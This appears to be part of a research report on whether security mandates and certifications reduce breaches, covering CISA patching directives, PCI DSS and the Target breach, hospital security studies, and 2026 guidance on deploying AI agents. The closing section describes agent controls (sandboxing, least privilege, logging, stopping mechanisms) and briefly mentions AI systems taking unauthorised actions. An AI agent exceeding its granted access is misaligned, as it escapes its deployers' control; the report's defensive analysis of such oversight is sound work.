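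The Bitsight study used outside scans of more than a million organisations worldwide, nearly all of which were free to ignore CISA's deadlines. These organisations took about 175 days to fix half of the catalogue flaws that Bitsight detected, compared with 621 days for other flaws. Part of the gap reflects severity, since nearly 60% of the catalogue flaws in the sample were critical, against 30% of the rest. But organisations also fixed critical flaws in the catalogue 2.6 times as fast as other critical flaws. They fixed medium-severity flaws at almost the same speed whether or not the flaws were in the catalogue.

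The catalogue itself may have sped up these repairs, because many private firms use it to set priorities. But news coverage and warnings from software makers would have the same effect, and the study can't separate these causes.

Edwards's comparison between federal agencies and other organisations is more useful, because both groups could read the catalogue but only the agencies had to follow it. On average, agencies fixed 63% more of the flaws by the deadline, a difference of about 15 percentage points. For critical flaws with a one-week deadline, agencies fixed 53.6% in time and other organisations fixed 34.2%.

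If the other organisations show what agencies would have done without a mandate, then out of every 100 of these critical flaws:

- agencies would have fixed 34 in time anyway
- the mandate got them to fix another 19 in time
- 46 were still open when the deadline passed.

The share moved, in the formula for the fall in incidents, is therefore about 19% (here a share of flaws, not of organisations). This is one of the clearest signs so far that a security mandate changes what organisations do, but it is far from full compliance with a legal duty to do one specific thing.

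Bitsight compared federal agencies with all other organisations. Agencies tend to be large, and Bitsight found that organisations with more employees fix flaws faster, so comparing agencies with companies of the same size would probably shrink the gap. Governments as a whole were among the slowest sectors, apparently because of state and local bodies, so being a government body doesn't explain why federal agencies were faster.

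The sample covers only about a fifth of the flaws in the catalogue, and almost all of those are visible from the internet. CISA scans for the same kind of flaw. Agencies may be much slower to fix machines that only their own tools can detect, and Bitsight's data can't show whether they are.

Bitsight also began looking for some flaws long after CISA had listed them. For example, it started detecting one flaw in Microsoft's Exchange email server only in September 2023, and its data show no organisation fixing that flaw on time, because those that had patched promptly no longer had the flaw to detect. Starting late makes all organisations look slower than they were, and if agencies patched faster than others, it hides more of their successes.

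The comparison also can't isolate the effect of Directive 22-01, because an earlier order, Directive 19-02, already required agencies to fix critical and high-severity flaws that CISA's scans found on internet-facing systems. The 19 points for critical flaws may come from both directives combined with several years of scanning and the dashboard. Medium-severity flaws would be a better test of the newer directive, since the older one did not cover them.

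A stronger test would compare flaws numbered in late 2020 with similar flaws numbered in early 2021. When the catalogue began, the default deadline was six months for the first group and two weeks for the second. If agencies fixed the 2021 flaws much faster and other organisations treated the two groups alike, the shorter deadline would be the likely cause. Bitsight probably already has the data, although there may be few flaws numbered that close to the start of 2021.

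### Do faster repairs mean fewer break-ins?

Bitsight measured repairs, not break-ins, so its study does not directly show whether agencies became safer. In the insurers' data, how quickly firms patch predicts insurance claims, but firms that chose to patch quickly may differ from agencies that were ordered to.

It isn't obvious how much agencies should gain from patching faster. A flaw enters the catalogue only after somebody has exploited it, so attackers always have a head start. CISA says that of the flaws attackers exploit, 42% are exploited on the day they become public and 75% within 28 days. But those figures describe when attackers first use a flaw, and most victims may be attacked later.

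Suppose agencies take 30 days to fix a flaw, and attackers break into 150 of their machines in that time. If the break-ins come at a steady five a day, fixing every machine on day 15 prevents half of them. If 100 come in the first three days and the other 50 are spread evenly over the rest, fixing every machine on day 15 prevents only about 28, or 19%. In that second case, a three-day deadline would prevent 50 break-ins, but the other 100 machines would still have an intruder inside after being patched.

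The Register reports that one federal agency missed a catalogue deadline by more than three months, and that intruders got in through the unpatched flaw in Adobe's ColdFusion software. Meeting the deadline might well have stopped them.

The 2025 breach at the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) is less encouraging. Intruders used stolen credentials to enter its Citrix remote-access system on 22 June and later took employees' data. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) dismissed FEMA's IT staff, saying they had failed to enforce MFA and fix critical flaws, according to SC Media. GovExec (2025) reports that the suspected flaw was CitrixBleed 2.0, which lets an attacker piece together login credentials from a device's memory and get around MFA. CISA did not add that flaw to the catalogue until 10 July, so if the intruders used it, an agency could have met every deadline and still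 suffered the breach.

In a more recent case, Winter and Satter (2026) reported in *Exclusive-Accenture contractor removed from FBI following damaging data breach, sources say* that the FBI removed an Accenture contractor in October 2026 over a breach that exposed personal details of thousands of its employees. The FBI blamed a missed update to PeopleSoft, the software behind its jobs site (Kovacs, 2026, *FBI Blames Contractor's Missed Patch for ShinyHunters Breach*). CISA's deadlines also cover systems that contractors run for agencies, so if the flaw was in the catalogue, the missed update was a failure to comply rather than a gap in the rule.

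Three breaches can't show whether the directive works, because nobody reports the break-ins that a prompt patch prevented. CISA could get better evidence from its own records. Its scans show roughly how long each agency left each flaw open, and it hears about many of the agencies' incidents. It could check whether agencies that took longer to patch a given flaw were more likely to be breached through it. Careless agencies would still differ from careful ones in other ways, but this comparison would at least exclude incidents that patching could not have stopped.

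### What the annual reviews add

Agencies also face a much broader requirement. The Federal Information Security Modernization Act of 2014 (FISMA) requires each agency's inspector general, an internal watchdog, to arrange a yearly review of the agency's whole security programme. Reviewers rate the programme on a five-level scale, and Level 4 normally counts as effective. In 2022 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal bodies for Congress, reported that only 7 of 23 large civilian agencies had effective programmes in fiscal year 2020. Results were similar in the three previous years.

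These reviews are independent, so they deserve more trust than Australian agencies' reports about themselves. But an overall rating is hard to use because it combines so many things. An agency could halve the time it takes to patch and still be rated "not effective" because of poor planning or training. GAO recommended a more precise scale, partly because progress doesn't show up in a rating of "effective" or "not effective". When an agency misses a catalogue deadline, by contrast, it can see which machine to fix.

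The broad reviews are still useful because checking whether an agency patched each flaw by its deadline won't show that it has no backups or lets too many people administer its systems. FEMA's lack of MFA is another weakness that a patching rule doesn't cover.

Neither approach can be judged by the number of incidents that agencies report. Federal agencies reported about 77,000 incidents in fiscal year 2015 and a little over 30,000 the year after. The number fell because new guidelines told agencies to stop reporting failed probes of their networks and incidents that did not involve computers. A control introduced in 2015 could therefore have appeared to reduce incidents even if it had no effect. The total also gives an infected laptop the same weight as the theft of a personnel database.

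### The 2026 replacement

On 10 June 2026 CISA issued Directive 26-04, which revokes Directives 22-01 and 19-02 (Smith, 2026, *CISA Orders Federal Civilian Agencies to Prioritize Vulnerability Patching by Risk*). The catalogue remains in use, but whether a vulnerability is listed in it is now only one of four factors that determine the patching deadline. The other three are whether the machine is exposed to the public, whether an attacker can automate every step of the attack, and whether a successful attack gives total or only partial control (CISA, 2026, *BOD 26-04*).

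The directive sorts flaws into five tiers based on the 16 possible combinations of answers to four yes-or-no questions, according to Tenable, a security company. Agencies have three days to patch a flaw if all four answers point to high risk. They have two weeks for many other flaws and as long as two months for some. The least urgent can wait until the machine's next major upgrade, according to Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk*.

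CISA's main reason for the three-day limit is that AI helps attackers exploit flaws sooner. Chris Butera, a senior CISA official, told reporters that defenders can't take weeks to patch systems that attackers can exploit "autonomously" and "en masse" (Satter, 2026, *US shortens cyber fix window to three days as AI threats rise*).

FedRAMP (2026), the programme that certifies cloud services for federal use, says agencies had to update their policies by 7 August 2026 and must follow the new timelines from 7 December. CISA was already setting very short deadlines before December. On 27 October, Federal News Network's *CISA gives agencies days to patch critical PHP bugs* (2026) reported that agencies had until 29 October to fix flaws in PHP, a programming language that many websites use.

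Most agencies probably can't keep up. In Bitsight's data, agencies missed 46% of one-week deadlines for critical flaws, and the new deadline is three days. The law firm Wiley Rein, in *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026), calls the timelines "aggressive, bordering on unrealistic". It adds that agencies may struggle to verify whether an attack can be automated, and that the guidance doesn't address flaws that have no patch or that attackers exploit before CISA lists them. The new directive also lets agencies put off low-risk work, which should free some staff for urgent cases.

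FedRAMP will require cloud providers to follow matching rules from 7 December and will revoke the certification of any that still don't comply after 7 March 2027. Providers must also assume that an attack can be automated unless they have evidence that it can't. This is a sensible response to Wiley Rein's point about verification, because a provider that doesn't know whether an attack can be automated gets the shorter deadline.

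In the most dangerous cases, agencies must now check whether anyone broke in before they applied the patch, which may be the most valuable change for researchers. In its guidance, CISA tells agencies to collect evidence from a machine's memory first, since switching the machine off would destroy it, and to report what they found within 72 hours of the flaw's listing. If CISA gathers these reports, it will know how many exposed machines attackers had reached and how long each had been open to attack. Agencies must check whether or not they suspect a break-in, so the results would depend much less on who noticed an attack. The results could show how many break-ins a three-day deadline prevents compared with a two-week one, which nobody has yet measured.

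## Payment cards and hospitals: certified organisations that were breached

CISA scans federal agencies itself, whereas the card networks require merchants to hire private companies to check them. Several large merchants have passed these checks and then had a breach within a year.

### How the card standard binds merchants

Visa, Mastercard and three other card networks set up the PCI Security Standards Council, which maintains the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS). To take cards, a shop needs an account with a bank, which requires the shop to show that it complies and must in turn satisfy the card networks (Rahaman, Wang and Yao, 2020, *Security Certification in Payment Card Industry*). The duty is mostly contractual. US federal law does not impose the standard, though a few state laws refer to it.

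How closely anyone checks depends roughly on how many card transactions a merchant handles in a year:

- Above 6 million, a Qualified Security Assessor must audit the merchant on site.
- Between 1 million and 6 million, the merchant may or may not need an on-site audit.
- Below 1 million, the merchant needs only a questionnaire about itself and a quarterly remote scan by an Approved Scanning Vendor. Larger merchants need these too.

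Most merchants are in the last group. They choose and pay their own scanning company, and large merchants normally hire their on-site assessor too. Rahaman and colleagues point out that a strict scanner may lose customers to a lenient one. The council partly counters this by testing scanners before it approves them and removing some from its list after complaints.

A scan also covers very little of the standard. The fullest questionnaire for merchants has 340 questions, and Rahaman and colleagues judged that a scanner could automatically verify 31 of them, or 9%. Small merchants vouch for the rest themselves. The researchers found no direct legal penalty for false answers, although a card network may fine a merchant whose failure to comply leads to a breach. As with statements to insurers, the answers tend to be checked after an incident rather than before.

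### Target in 2013

Target, the American retailer, was large enough to need a full assessment. John Mulligan, its finance chief, told senators that the security company Trustwave certified Target on 20 September 2013 (Mulligan, 2014, *Written Questions for the Record of Chairman Leahy for John J. Mulligan*). He also said that Target had met about 300 requirements and that intruders got in on 12 November, 53 days after the certification (Mulligan, 2014, *Written Testimony Before the Senate Committee on Commerce, Science, & Transportation*). The intruders took details of about 40 million payment cards and personal data on up to 70 million customers.

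The Senate Commerce Committee's *A "Kill Chain" Analysis of the 2013 Target Data Breach* (2014) reconstructs the attack from public reports. The intruders stole a login from Fazio, a small refrigeration contractor that used Target's systems for billing and managing projects. After using it to get into Target's systems, they reached the cash registers and installed software that copied card numbers from the registers' memory. MFA might have stopped them, but Target rarely asked low-level contractors to use it. The card standard required MFA for remote access to the payment network, but the billing system was not technically part of it.

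The certificate had the same boundary. Target told investors that the assessor had approved "the portion of our network that handles payment card information". The standard lets a merchant leave other systems out of the assessment only if barriers separate them from that portion. Verizon began testing Target's network for the company days after the breach became public, and a leaked report on those tests suggests that the barriers were missing. According to KrebsOnSecurity (2015), the testers found no controls limiting their access to any system, including the registers. They took over a deli scale and then communicated with checkout registers in a different store. They also cracked 86% of about 547,000 passwords within a week.

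Target neither confirmed nor denied that the report was genuine. The tests began three months after the certification, so some barriers may have disappeared in between, but it seems more likely that the assessor accepted a boundary that existed mostly in documentation. Australian agencies often misjudged their own controls, and an outside assessor apparently made the same kind of mistake here.

Other failures would have been hard for any yearly assessment to catch. An assessor can confirm that a company has security software, but will find it much harder to confirm that staff will respond to its alerts during a busy period. Target's software raised alerts as the intruders installed their tools, and staff did not act on them. Verizon also found that Target scanned its network thoroughly for flaws but fixed them late or not at all.

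The standard itself did not require merchants to encrypt card data at the register or on their internal networks, the council's technology chief, Troy Leach, said in an article reposted on BreachExchange, a mailing list. A merchant could therefore follow the encryption rules and still leave card numbers readable to this kind of software.

When Verizon tested Target's systems from the internet in February 2014, it couldn't take control of any of them. Target had begun repairs by then, so its defences may have been weaker earlier. But the result still shows that a company can do well in a remote test, the only outside check that most merchants get, soon after testers inside its network have reached everything.

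### Why "no breached firm was compliant" proves little

Target was one of a growing number of firms that reported a breach less than a year after passing their inspection, according to Digital Transactions. The standard's defenders reply that such firms had stopped complying by the time of the breach. Their best statistic comes from Verizon's *2017 Payment Security Report* (2017). Verizon investigated nearly 300 card breaches between 2010 and 2016, and none of the victims was fully compliant at the time. In its press release, Verizon said its findings demonstrated a link between compliance and the ability to withstand attacks.

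Vijayan (2015) reports an even stronger claim from the PCI Security Standards Council, that firms which fully comply cannot be breached, so any breached firm must have failed to comply. By that argument, no breach could count against the standard. The council later took a more modest position in its reply to Verizon's finding, quoting Leach as saying that security can't start and end with compliance.

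To see how weak the statistic is, suppose the standard is useless and 3% of 10,000 merchants are breached each year whether or not they comply. The number of compliant merchants among the 300 victims then depends only on how common full compliance is.

| Merchants fully compliant at any moment | Expected compliant victims out of 300 | Chance of finding none |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 90 | Practically zero |
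| 10% | 30 | Practically zero |
| 1% | 3 | 5% |
| 0.3% | 0.9 | 41% |

A useless standard can easily produce Verizon's result if full compliance is rare enough. Full compliance is hard to maintain because a company loses it by missing a single requirement. Verizon (2015) found that only 29% of companies still fully complied less than a year after passing.

The low rate of compliance can't explain the result by itself, because 29% is far above 0.3%. Among the companies that Verizon assessed between yearly validations, the share in full compliance rose from 11.1% in 2012 to 55.4% in 2016. Even at 11.1%, we would expect about 33 of the 300 victims to have been compliant if the standard had no effect.

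The other part of the explanation is that investigators look much harder after a breach. An ordinary assessment typically takes a week or two, whereas a forensic team knows that somebody got in and works backwards to find out how. The standard has some 300 requirements covering passwords, updates, access, logs and much else, so almost any way in will involve a failure to meet at least one. Intruders also create failures, for example by switching off logs.

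Suppose 30% of the 10,000 merchants would pass an ordinary assessment, but a forensic team would find at least one fault in 99% of those. Only 0.3% of merchants would then comply by the forensic team's standard. If compliance prevents no breaches, there is still a 41% chance that none of the 300 victims will count as compliant (last row of the table).

Comparing individual requirements is more informative, because most firms meet most of them. For example, 80.1% of the breached firms failed the requirement to protect stored card data, compared with 23% of the firms that Verizon assessed in 2016. If the two groups were otherwise alike and were inspected equally strictly, firms that met the requirement would have been breached about 93% less often than firms that failed it. That estimate is close to the 92% claimed for Cyber Essentials and is no better supported. The breaches go back to 2010,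 when fewer firms complied. The assessed firms were also mostly very large, according to eWeek's *PCI DSS Compliance Does Not Mean Companies Are Secure From Breaches*, and many of the breached firms may not have been.

Still, strict inspection could explain the whole gap only if investigators found a fault in about three-quarters of the firms that an ordinary assessor would pass on this requirement. That is a large share, so some of the gap is probably a real benefit of protecting stored data. Verizon could find out how much by also sending its forensic teams to similar merchants that had not suffered a breach, ideally without telling the teams which merchants had been breached.

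Verizon's assessments are better evidence about whether a requirement puts controls in place. Security Management's *Payment Problems* reports that full compliance fell after 2016 and stood at 27.9% in 2019, although merchants that don't comply can in principle lose the right to take cards. But the average company lacked only 5.8% of the controls in 2016, so a firm can be "not fully compliant" because of one late review or because it has no working defences.

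### A shop with 35 planted faults

Rahaman and colleagues tested the scanning companies. They built a realistic online shop with 35 security faults, 29 of which a remote scanner should be able to detect. They bought scans or used free trials from six companies. After each scan, they fixed only what the company told them to fix and ordered another scan, repeating this until the shop passed. Two of the companies were not on the council's approved list, but some real merchants used unapproved companies.

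| Scanner's price | Approved by the council | Faults detected, out of 29 | Faults left when the shop passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2,190 a year | Yes | 21 | 7 |
| $250 a year | Yes | 16 | 15 |
| $2,995 a year, and $495 a year | Yes (both) | 17 | 18 |
| $59 a quarter | No | 16 | 20 |
| $67 a month | No | 7 | 25 |

The third row covers two companies because the cheaper one used the more expensive one's scanning system, so a merchant could pay six times as much for the same scan.

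All six companies certified a shop that still sent customers' login details over an unencrypted connection. None found the two places where an attacker could send commands to the database through a login form. Such faults are hard to find from outside, and four general-purpose website scanners that the researchers tried did little better. More worryingly, all six companies noticed that the shop's database was open to the internet, which should have meant automatic failure, but four chose not to require a fix. We would expect this if scanning companies compete for customers who want to pass, although six companies are too few to show that competition was the cause.

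The researchers then ran 17 harmless checks on 1,203 real websites that took card payments and found that 86% had at least one fault that should have prevented certification. This figure is less solid than the result from the test shop, because Rahaman and colleagues assumed that most of the sites had passed a scan, as banks require, without confirming it. Much of the total also comes from the 63% of sites that did not check whether scripts loaded from elsewhere had been altered. More immediately dangerous faults were less common. For example, 14% of sites did not force visitors onto an encrypted connection, and 5% had a database port open to the internet.

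Both experiments show that an independent test can be unreliable evidence of whether the controls are in place, which is a problem for any scheme that relies on such a test. Neither experiment measured breaches.

### What version 4 changed

All of these results concern older versions of the card standard. Version 4 replaced version 3.2.1 at the end of March 2024, and the last of its new requirements became mandatory on 31 March 2025. Several of them address weaknesses described above:

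- Merchants must use MFA for all access over a network to the systems that handle card data. The old rule covered only administrators and people connecting from outside.
- They must keep a list of the scripts on their payment pages, make sure that nobody has altered them, and watch the pages for tampering.
- They must document which systems are in scope and confirm this at least once a year.

Version 4 also lets a merchant with an on-site assessor meet many requirements in its own way, as long as it achieves the stated objective. The assessor then has to design a test for the merchant's approach. Like the outcomes in ASD Essentials, this gives a capable organisation useful freedom and makes the assessor's judgement matter more.

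The new version did not change who pays. In January 2025 the council dropped the script requirements for merchants that outsource all their card handling and assess themselves. These merchants must instead confirm that their site is not susceptible to script attacks, so many small shops now make a general statement about their security rather than apply a specific control. Repeating the test-shop experiment under version 4 would show whether scanners have become stricter. The original experiment cost the researchers only about $1,200 in scanning fees.

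### Hospitals that bought security without using it well

An organisation can also have every required control and get little benefit because nobody has built the controls into daily work. Angst, Block and colleagues (2017), in *When Do IT Security Investments Matter?*, call this symbolic adoption, as opposed to substantive adoption, in which staff rely on the control. They studied between 3,998 and 5,882 American hospitals a year from 2005 to 2013. For each hospital, they counted how many of about ten security technologies it had, such as encryption, firewalls and intrusion detection, and recorded whether it had a publicly reported breach.

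The researchers expected hospitals with more technologies to have fewer breaches and found the opposite. Each extra technology was associated with about 40% higher odds of a breach in 2005, and the association did not weaken over time. An obvious possible explanation, as in the Israeli survey, is that breaches led hospitals to add technologies, but the result largely held when the researchers compared technologies in one year with breaches in the next. Hospitals with more technology may also have more data to steal or be better at noticing a theft.

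The researchers then used a statistical model to divide the hospitals into two groups with different breach trends. One group's risk stayed roughly flat after 2006, while the other's climbed steeply. By 2013 the estimated chance of a breach was 38 percentage points higher in the second group. They called the hospitals in this group symbolic adopters. These hospitals tended to be smaller, older, for-profit or religious, and to belong to smaller hospital chains. Teaching hospitals were more often in the first group.

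The labels are weakly supported because nobody observed whether staff at these hospitals used their security tools. The model sorted hospitals by their breach records, so the finding that "symbolic" hospitals had more breaches partly follows from how the groups were formed. Small, old hospitals may well have adopted controls superficially, but they may also have had less money, older equipment or fewer specialists.

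The study's coefficients also fit the theory poorly. If symbolic adoption makes security tools less effective, an extra tool should protect symbolic adopters less than substantive ones. In 2013, an extra tool was associated with roughly 40% higher odds of a breach among symbolic adopters, but about 70% higher odds among the supposedly substantive ones. These estimates are imprecise and the difference could be due to chance, but they provide no evidence that security tools worked better for substantive adopters.

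The count of 938 breaches also needs to be read with care, because Angst and colleagues counted a breach at a hospital chain against every hospital in the chain. Their reason was that most chains share an index of patients. One incident at a large chain could therefore add dozens of breaches to the count. An earlier study that did not count this way found 234 hospitals with a breach between 2005 and 2010, compared with 515 in theirs.

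Symbolic adoption is still a plausible explanation for why having a control predicts so little, and it fits the weak results for MFA in the insurers' questionnaires. But the hospital study largely assumes the distinction between symbolic and real adoption rather than demonstrating it. A better study would measure use directly, for instance by counting the logins that went through MFA, before looking at the breaches.

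### Attesting to "meaningful use"

Under a programme called meaningful use, the American government paid hospitals and doctors to adopt electronic health records if they declared that they met certain standards, including one for security. *Protect Electronic Health Information*, a guide from the records software company SOAPware, reproduces the security measure for doctors. It required a single "yes" to declare that the practice had analysed its security risks, installed updates as necessary and corrected the weaknesses it found.

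Kwon and Johnson (2018), in *Meaningful Healthcare Security*, compared hospitals that attested with similar hospitals that did not, before and after the attestation. This is a stronger design than a simple comparison. The results depended on the kind of breach:

- Breaches by outsiders fell in the short term, but there was no further improvement the following year.
- Accidental breaches by staff rose at first and fell in the longer term.
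- Deliberate breaches by staff showed no link with attestation.

The first result is mildly encouraging for self-attestation. A hospital that must declare that it has looked for weaknesses may actually look for them, fix the easiest ones and then stop, which would produce a single drop. The early rise in accidents may have come from staff learning new software, or from hospitals noticing mistakes they used to miss.

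However, it is hard to attribute the fall in break-ins to the security question alone, because hospitals attested to a whole package, including the new records system, and chose when to do so. A hospital that had just reorganised its computer systems would be ready to attest and might have had fewer break-ins anyway. The lack of any effect on breaches by dishonest staff is unsurprising, since basic controls do little to prevent them.

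In an earlier study of 243 hospitals, *Health-Care Security Strategies for Data Protection and Regulatory Compliance* (2013), Kwon and Johnson tried to separate the effect of compliance on breaches from the effect of breaches on compliance. Among hospitals with mature security operations, compliance did not affect actual security, perhaps because they already had the required controls. Breaches did reduce compliance, though the study measured compliance as the hospitals perceived it. If card merchants react in the same way, breaches caused some of the failures that Verizon found afterwards, rather than the other way round.

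## What governments and insurers now ask of organisations that deploy AI agents

By late 2026, security agencies in at least six countries had published advice on deploying AI agents, but very little of it is compulsory. Some binding rules apply to agents, depending on the agent's purpose, the deployer's sector or the data involved. None of the rules described below requires every deployer to put a fixed list of controls in place before an agent goes live.

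### Advice to deployers

The broadest document is *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, by the Australian Signals Directorate and five partner agencies, which CISA (2026) announced on 1 May. It is not a short list, since it has 18 prerequisites in an appendix and recommends more than 100 other practices for designing, developing, deploying and operating agents. It also advises organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. A bank that used an agent to approve loans would go against this advice however well it secured the agent, but it would face no penalty because the document is only general guidance.

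Britain's NCSC followed on 20 August with interim advice, after several incidents in which AI systems took unauthorised actions. Mascellino (2026), in *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*, reports that formal guidance will eventually replace it. The advice is mainly for organisations that give agents a lot of autonomy. Its best-known recommendation is to run agents in a sandbox, a closed environment that limits what they can reach. Turner, in *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security*, says the NCSC wants this at all times, whereas Mascellino presents it as a recommendation for higher-risk deployments. A rule would have to specify which, since that determines how many deployers need a sandbox.

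Australia has gone furthest in turning such advice into separate, numbered controls. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Information security manual September 2026 changes* (2026) lists several new controls for agents in the Information Security Manual, the government's full catalogue of security controls. They are worded as recommendations. Under Australia's protective security rules, however, core federal bodies are to apply the manual according to risk, so they should at least have a reason for leaving a control out. That gives these controls more force than the other advice, though much less than the Essential Eight mandate.

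ASD has also published guidance on harnesses, the software around a model that plans its tasks, gives it tools and checks its output. The Australian Signals Directorate's announcement, *ASD releases new guidance on the agentic AI harnesses*, says the harness influences security, governance and operational risk. In an earlier update on cyber defence, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) noted that a good harness can matter as much as the model for what a system can do. An organisation could therefore make an agent much more capable, and more dangerous, by changing only the harness, and a rule that applied only when a deployer adopted a new model would not cover that change.

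Singapore has two voluntary documents. The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Securing Agentic AI* (2026) presents an addendum to the agency's guidelines on securing AI. The agency released the addendum for public consultation. The companion guide lists measures that system owners "may consider". Computer Weekly reports that IMDA, another Singaporean authority, calls its governance framework for agents a "living document" and is writing guidelines for testing agents. Those guidelines could matter more than another list of controls, because an inspector needs an agreed way to decide whether a deployer has passed.

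The most recent American document is *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (October 2026), which NIST wrote with CISA and the National Security Agency. It uses the term "super intelligence agents" but defines it to cover AI agents in general. The ten practices are voluntary and mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents. NIST says only that they "may also apply to deployers".

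NIST has also been adapting its main catalogue of security controls to AI, through sets of changes called overlays. The overlays for agents were still in development in March 2026, according to *Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), a comment to NIST from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a Washington think tank. FDD argued that the existing catalogue assumes an organisation can trace each action to a particular user, which is hard when agents create other agents.

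The government could require federal systems to apply the overlays without any new law, by adding them to the minimum set of NIST controls those systems must already have. FDD went further and asked for federal purchasing rules to require both compliance with updated NIST engineering standards and "least agency", which means giving an agent no more autonomy than its task needs.

### Laws that already cover some agents

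The EU AI Act puts most of its duties on providers, the companies that develop AI systems, but Article 26 also binds organisations that deploy "high-risk" systems. These are systems for purposes such as choosing job applicants, assessing people's creditworthiness or running critical infrastructure. Deployers must:

- follow the provider's instructions for use
- assign oversight to people with the training and authority to do it
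- monitor the system, and suspend its use if they have reason to think it presents a serious enough risk
- keep the logs it generates automatically for at least six months, where they control them
- tell the provider and the authorities about serious incidents.

A deployer that breaks these rules can face a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The Act originally set August 2026 as the start date for these duties. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as recruitment.

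Article 26 covers part of what the security agencies recommend, mainly oversight, logs and incident reports. It does not require deployers to give each agent its own account or to limit its access. Whether it applies depends on what a system is for rather than what it can do. An agent that sorts job applications is probably high-risk, but one that can pay any supplier from the company's bank account probably isn't, even though an attacker could do more damage with it.

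American federal agencies have had a similar rule since April 2025, when the White House budget office issued memorandum M-25-21. It gave agencies a year to apply minimum practices to "high-impact" AI, including testing before use, an impact assessment, continuing monitoring and human oversight. Agencies must stop using systems that don't comply, unless a senior official grants a waiver. This is close to a deployment floor, but its purpose is to protect people's rights and safety, and it too applies only to certain uses.

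Other rules cover agents without mentioning them. The EU's NIS2 directive requires many organisations in sectors such as energy, transport and health to control access to their systems, keep track of their equipment and software, and report significant incidents, with a first warning within 24 hours. The payment card standard requires merchants to limit application and system accounts to the access they need, which would include the account of an agent that handles card data. But these rules were mostly written with ordinary software in mind, so a company could meet them and still let an agent make large payments without anyone's approval.

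A company outside the regulated sectors that uses an agent for ordinary office work could comply with all the rules above without having most of the controls the security agencies recommend. Other countries and individual American states may have stricter rules.

### Insurers and certificates

Insurers could impose a minimum list sooner than governments, as they did with MFA. Some of their early changes for AI concerned which losses they would cover. Since January 2026, Verisk, which drafts standard wording for American insurers, has offered optional clauses that exclude harm caused by generative AI from general liability policies. Coalition, by contrast, added wording to some cyber policies in 2024 to confirm that they cover security failures caused by AI.

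Neither change specifies which controls a firm should have. A blanket exclusion gives a firm no reason to improve its security, because it loses cover however well it secures its agents. A discount for firms that pass a test would encourage improvement, but insurers would need claims data to set it, and Resilience's figures suggest that claims involving agents are still scarce.

Insurers' existing questions can also miss agents. A firm may truthfully say that every administrator uses MFA, while an agent with the same rights logs in with a stored key because it has no phone on which to confirm a login. ASD's September controls partly address this by recommending that software use automatically issued, short-lived credentials instead of permanent ones. An insurer could ask what share of a firm's agents still use permanent keys.

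Organisations can also pay an outside auditor to certify that they comply with ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI. But each organisation chooses most of its controls through its own risk assessment, so two certified companies may protect their agents very differently. In 2025 the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an American start-up, launched AIUC-1, a standard for agents that combines outside testing with insurance. AIUC-1 is closer to the Cyber Essentials model, but its main customers are companies that sell agents, so a deployer could buy a certified agent and then give it far too much access.

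### Eight recurring controls

The table compares the four sets of technical recommendations. A dash means that the control is absent from both news accounts of the British advice, from Australia's September changes, or from NIST's technical controls and the titles of its ten practices, depending on the set.

| Control | Joint guidance, May | British advice, August | Australian manual, September | American practices, October |
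|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inventory | Registry, compared regularly with the agents actually running | – | Register, regularly verified | – |
| Separate identity | Own cryptographic identity for each agent | Own identity for each agent | Own identity, shared with no person or other agent | – |
| Least privilege | Minimum access for the task | Minimum access, short-lived credentials | Minimum tools, functions and permissions | Minimum access to data, systems and tools |
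| Isolation | Separate environments for high-risk agents | Sandbox, with network access blocked by default where possible | – | Single-use infrastructure and a list of allowed connections |
| Human approval | Before high-impact actions | Human oversight for higher-risk uses | Before sensitive or high-impact actions | – |
| Logs | Comprehensive, and agents can't write to them | Protected, and unalterable where possible | Central record of tool use, outside requests and outputs | Collect and keep evidence |
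| Means of stopping the agent | Live monitoring and interruption | Immediate halt, including network and model access | – | Rapid blocking or termination |
| Incident reporting | – | – | – | Tell affected parties, the government and the public |

Only least privilege and logs appear in all four columns. The Australian column understates Australia's recommendations, because older parts of the manual already cover network separation and incident reporting for all systems. The agreement between columns is weaker evidence than four independent opinions would be, because ASD, NCSC and CISA helped write the joint guidance and each then helped produce one of the other three documents.

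None of these sources reports a measured fall in incidents from any of the eight controls. The joint guidance supports its recommendations with invented scenarios, such as a procurement agent whose excessive access lets an attacker change contracts and approve payments. Real incidents prompted the British advice, but the NCSC expects good practice to change as the evidence develops. The controls are therefore based on expert judgement, much as Britain's five controls were in 2014. They may well work, since several are old security principles applied to new software.

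### What an outsider could check

The joint guidance says that weak evaluation methods make reliable validation of agent security "nearly impossible". If so, an inspector can't certify that an agent will behave well. But an inspector can often check the software and accounts around it. For example, an inspector can confirm that the agent's account has no right to make payments, which doesn't require predicting the agent's behaviour.

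**Inventory.** ASD's register should list each agent's identifier, owner, purpose, accounts, credentials, tools, permissions and data sources. An inspector can't find missing agents by reading the register alone, so they have to draw a sample from another source, such as records of which programs connect to AI models. If they pick 60 agents at random from those records and find all 60 in the register, they can be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of the agents in the records are missing from the register. This check still misses agents that staff run through personal accounts.

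The joint guidance also suggests denying access to any agent that isn't in the registry, which is useful because it gives staff a practical reason to register their agents. But somebody has to decide what counts as one agent. Microsoft's MDASH, a system for finding software flaws, coordinates more than 100 specialised agents, and some agents create temporary helpers as they work. A company could list all of these separately or as a single entry.

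A separate identity for each agent is one of the easiest controls to test, because an inspector can check a list of accounts to see whether an agent shares one with an employee or another agent. Separate accounts don't prevent an attack by themselves, but without them investigators can't tell from the logs whether a person or an agent made a payment.

**Least privilege.** ASD's most precise rule concerns agents that act for a user. When the agent uses a tool, it should have only the permissions that both the user and the agent have for that task:

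effective permissions = user's permissions ∩ agent's permissions for the task

Suppose an HR agent can read everyone's salary, but the employee asking it questions can read only their own. Under this rule, the agent can't show the employee anyone else's salary. Otherwise, the employee could use the agent to get around the limits on their own account, a problem known as a "confused deputy".

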